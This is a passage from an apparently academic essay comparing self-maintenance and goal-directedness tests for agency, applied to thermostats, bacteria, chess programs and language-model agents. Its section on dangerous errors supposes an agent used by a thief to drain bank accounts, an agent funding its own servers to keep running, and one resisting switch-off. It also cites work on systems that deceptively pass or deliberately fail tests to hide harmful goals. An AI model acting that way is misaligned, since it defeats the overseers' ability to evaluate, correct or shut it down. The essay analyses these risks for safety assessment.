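Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that judgments about agency depend on them. A train's speed also depends on the frame of reference, but a passenger and someone on the platform can each work out what the other will measure. Nobody has a rule like that for agency. Abel and colleagues leave it to later work to define frames precisely and to determine how to choose one, though they mention predictive power as a possible standard.

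Self-maintenance might provide a frame that no observer chooses. A cell's boundary would come from how its processes depend on one another, and its norm from the fact that it can fall apart. An experimenter can investigate both by blocking one process and seeing which others run down. Experimenters who disagree about what "agent" means should still see the same processes run down.

This reply, which Abel and colleagues do not discuss, meets only part of their challenge. Biologists still have to choose a time scale, and they can count a pair of symbiotic cells as one system or two. But they can't make these choices freely, since a rock doesn't rebuild itself on any time scale. More importantly, this frame supplies only one kind of norm. It can show that a bacterium needs food, but not whether a chess program is trying to win. Showing that requires another frame, which has to be defended by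 how well it predicts what the program will do.

### Separating persistence from control

Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, measures persistence and control separately in a small simulated world. A system moves around a ring of positions on a limited budget and can use some of it to repair damage. Tsiokos measures persistence by the system's viability kernel, the largest set of safe states in which the system always has an action within its budget that is certain to keep it in the set. The measure of control is empowerment over the system's later position, counting only actions within its budget.

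Empowerment and the size of the viability kernel can vary independently to some extent. In one version of the world, the effect of a move depended on when the system made it, so right-then-left could lead somewhere different from left-then-right. This feature didn't change the size of the viability kernel or empowerment over one move, which had a median of 1.05 bits either way. Over two moves, empowerment was 1.66 bits with the feature and 1.12 bits without it. By contrast, when Tsiokos removed the ability to repair damage, the viability kernel was empty.

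Tsiokos also shows how a researcher can credit a system with control it doesn't have. If an outside clock determines what happens next, and the researcher mistakes the clock's signal for the system's own action, the system appears to have one bit of empowerment when it has none. Someone could make this mistake about a software assistant that a timer starts every hour.

The viability kernel is a poor guide to self-maintenance, because it is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. The forager with room for 30 units of energy survives for about 2.9 million steps on average, yet its kernel is empty because an unlucky run could always kill it. A stone in a safe place has a large kernel, since doing nothing keeps it safe. The model also cannot show control without persistence, because Tsiokos sets empowerment to zero whenever the kernel is empty. Neither measure detects goals, as Tsiokos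 acknowledges. A system may be able to reach many places without trying to reach any of them.

### Where the tests disagree

The table compares two self-maintenance tests with the four goal tests. The researchers judged only a few of these cases themselves, notably the thermostat. The other verdicts come from applying their definitions.

| System | Maintains itself (2009 definition) | Needs its information to survive | Returns to a target | Agent or device | Adapts if its actions have new effects | Goal-directedness score |
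|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | No | Yes | Device | No | High, if its direction counts as a choice |
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes | Nearly a tie | Not without its designers | High |
| Hurricane | Disputed | Hardly | Yes, over warm sea | Device | No | Low for finding warm sea |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly a tie | Often only over generations | Moderate for finding food |
| Chess program | No | No, unless losing gets it deleted | Yes | Agent | Only if someone can give it new rules | High for winning |
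| Language-model agent | No | No, while others pay its costs | Yes, if it recovers from setbacks | Agent | Yes, if it notices the change | High for finishing its task |

The pendulum and the thermostat do well on Flint's definition and MacDermott and colleagues' score because both measures depend on the results a system brings about. Kenton and colleagues exclude them because neither would act differently if its actions stopped having those results. The self-maintenance tests exclude them because failing does not harm either one.

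The 2009 definition comes closer than most of the goal tests to counting a hurricane as an agent. A hurricane sustains itself, and over a warm sea it can regain its shape after a small disturbance. But it doesn't steer towards warm water, so atmospheric physics predicts its course better than a goal would.

The bacterium passes both self-maintenance tests but may fail Kenton and colleagues' test. A single cell with fixed receptors would keep swimming towards a chemical that had stopped leading to food. A population can adapt to such a change through natural selection, which then fills the role that designers fill for the thermostat. Orseau and colleagues' comparison is close because a short rule describes the swimming well: keep going while conditions improve, and otherwise turn at random.

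The goal tests and the self-maintenance tests differ most on software. A chess program and a language-model agent reach their goals against opposition, and those goals predict their behaviour far better than a list of their weights or code does. They fail the self-maintenance tests because people keep them running. Knowing that a system's weights are fixed doesn't settle Kenton and colleagues' question. For example, a language-model agent can stop using a command when a user tells it that the command now deletes files instead of copying them, even though its weights haven't changed.

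### Which errors are dangerous?

Suppose a thief tells a language-model agent to empty strangers' bank accounts, and pays for its servers a year in advance. Like the hospital's program, the agent would have no semantic information over the next month, and by the 2009 definition it would have no goal of its own. The strangers would still lose their money, and an inspector who looked only for systems that maintain themselves would miss the agent.

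An inspector who used Flint's definition would flag the thief's agent, along with every thermostat in the building. A false alarm about a thermostat does far less harm than overlooking the agent, so a goal test is the safer place to start for this purpose. But a test that flags everything that settles into a steady state gives the inspector little help in deciding what to examine first.

The range of conditions in which a system still reaches its target is more informative. *Agent*, an outline of research on what makes AI systems dangerous, describes the danger as something that strongly optimises the state of the world and would do so in a wide variety of environments. A thermostat copes with a cold day, but if someone opens a window, it can only leave the heater on. If one bank blocked the thief's agent, it might try another bank or a different method. Flint's measure of robustness, the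 number and size of the disturbances a system can overcome, would separate the two clearly. An attempt to switch the system off is one disturbance worth including.

Self-maintenance tests are still useful for predicting what will happen if people withdraw their support. If the thief stops paying, the agent's servers will eventually shut down, but an agent that earns the money for its own server fees could keep running.

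However, testing under many conditions may not reveal a capable system's goals. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with harmful goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a test, if doing so served those goals. It could then behave well in every condition the inspector tried and act on its harmful goals at the first real opportunity. This is another reason to look for goals inside a system as well as in its behaviour.

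### What has to stay the same?

The goal tests ignore survival, but they still require that the system's actions tend to produce the same outcome when conditions change, even if the actions themselves differ. The mouse goes left when the ice changes and right when it changes back, and this is the best evidence that it wants the cheese. If an investigator varied the conditions and found no outcome that the actions had in common, there would be no grounds for attributing one goal to the system rather than another.

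Orseau and colleagues' work suggests that a goal need not last for a whole path. On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An agent description with a single goal predicted this path worse than the device descriptions did. When the researchers allowed the goal to change along the way, the agent description scored much better than the device descriptions, even with a penalty for each change.

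In their scheme, changing goals at step 40 carries a penalty of about ln 41 + ln 4, or 5.1 nats. A move that is the best of four for the new goal offsets at most ln 4, or 1.4 nats, compared with a random guess. The new goal therefore has to guide about four moves before it is worth assuming. Without such a penalty, an investigator could explain almost any path by supposing a new goal at every step.

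This regularity is much weaker than the invariant in the survival argument. A goal has to hold across different conditions for some stretch of behaviour, but it needn't last as long as the system does, and it doesn't matter who maintains it. A goal that lasts only until an operator edits the agent's instructions still counts.

The investigator still has to decide which conditions to vary. A chess program that beats every opponent on an ordinary board may fail on a board with nine columns. Any system will fail if conditions change enough, so this failure doesn't show that the program was never trying to win. A claim about a system's goal is therefore incomplete unless it states the conditions in which the system pursued it. For GPT-OSS-20B, these included rotated and reflected grids, but on some grids a useless key led it off course.
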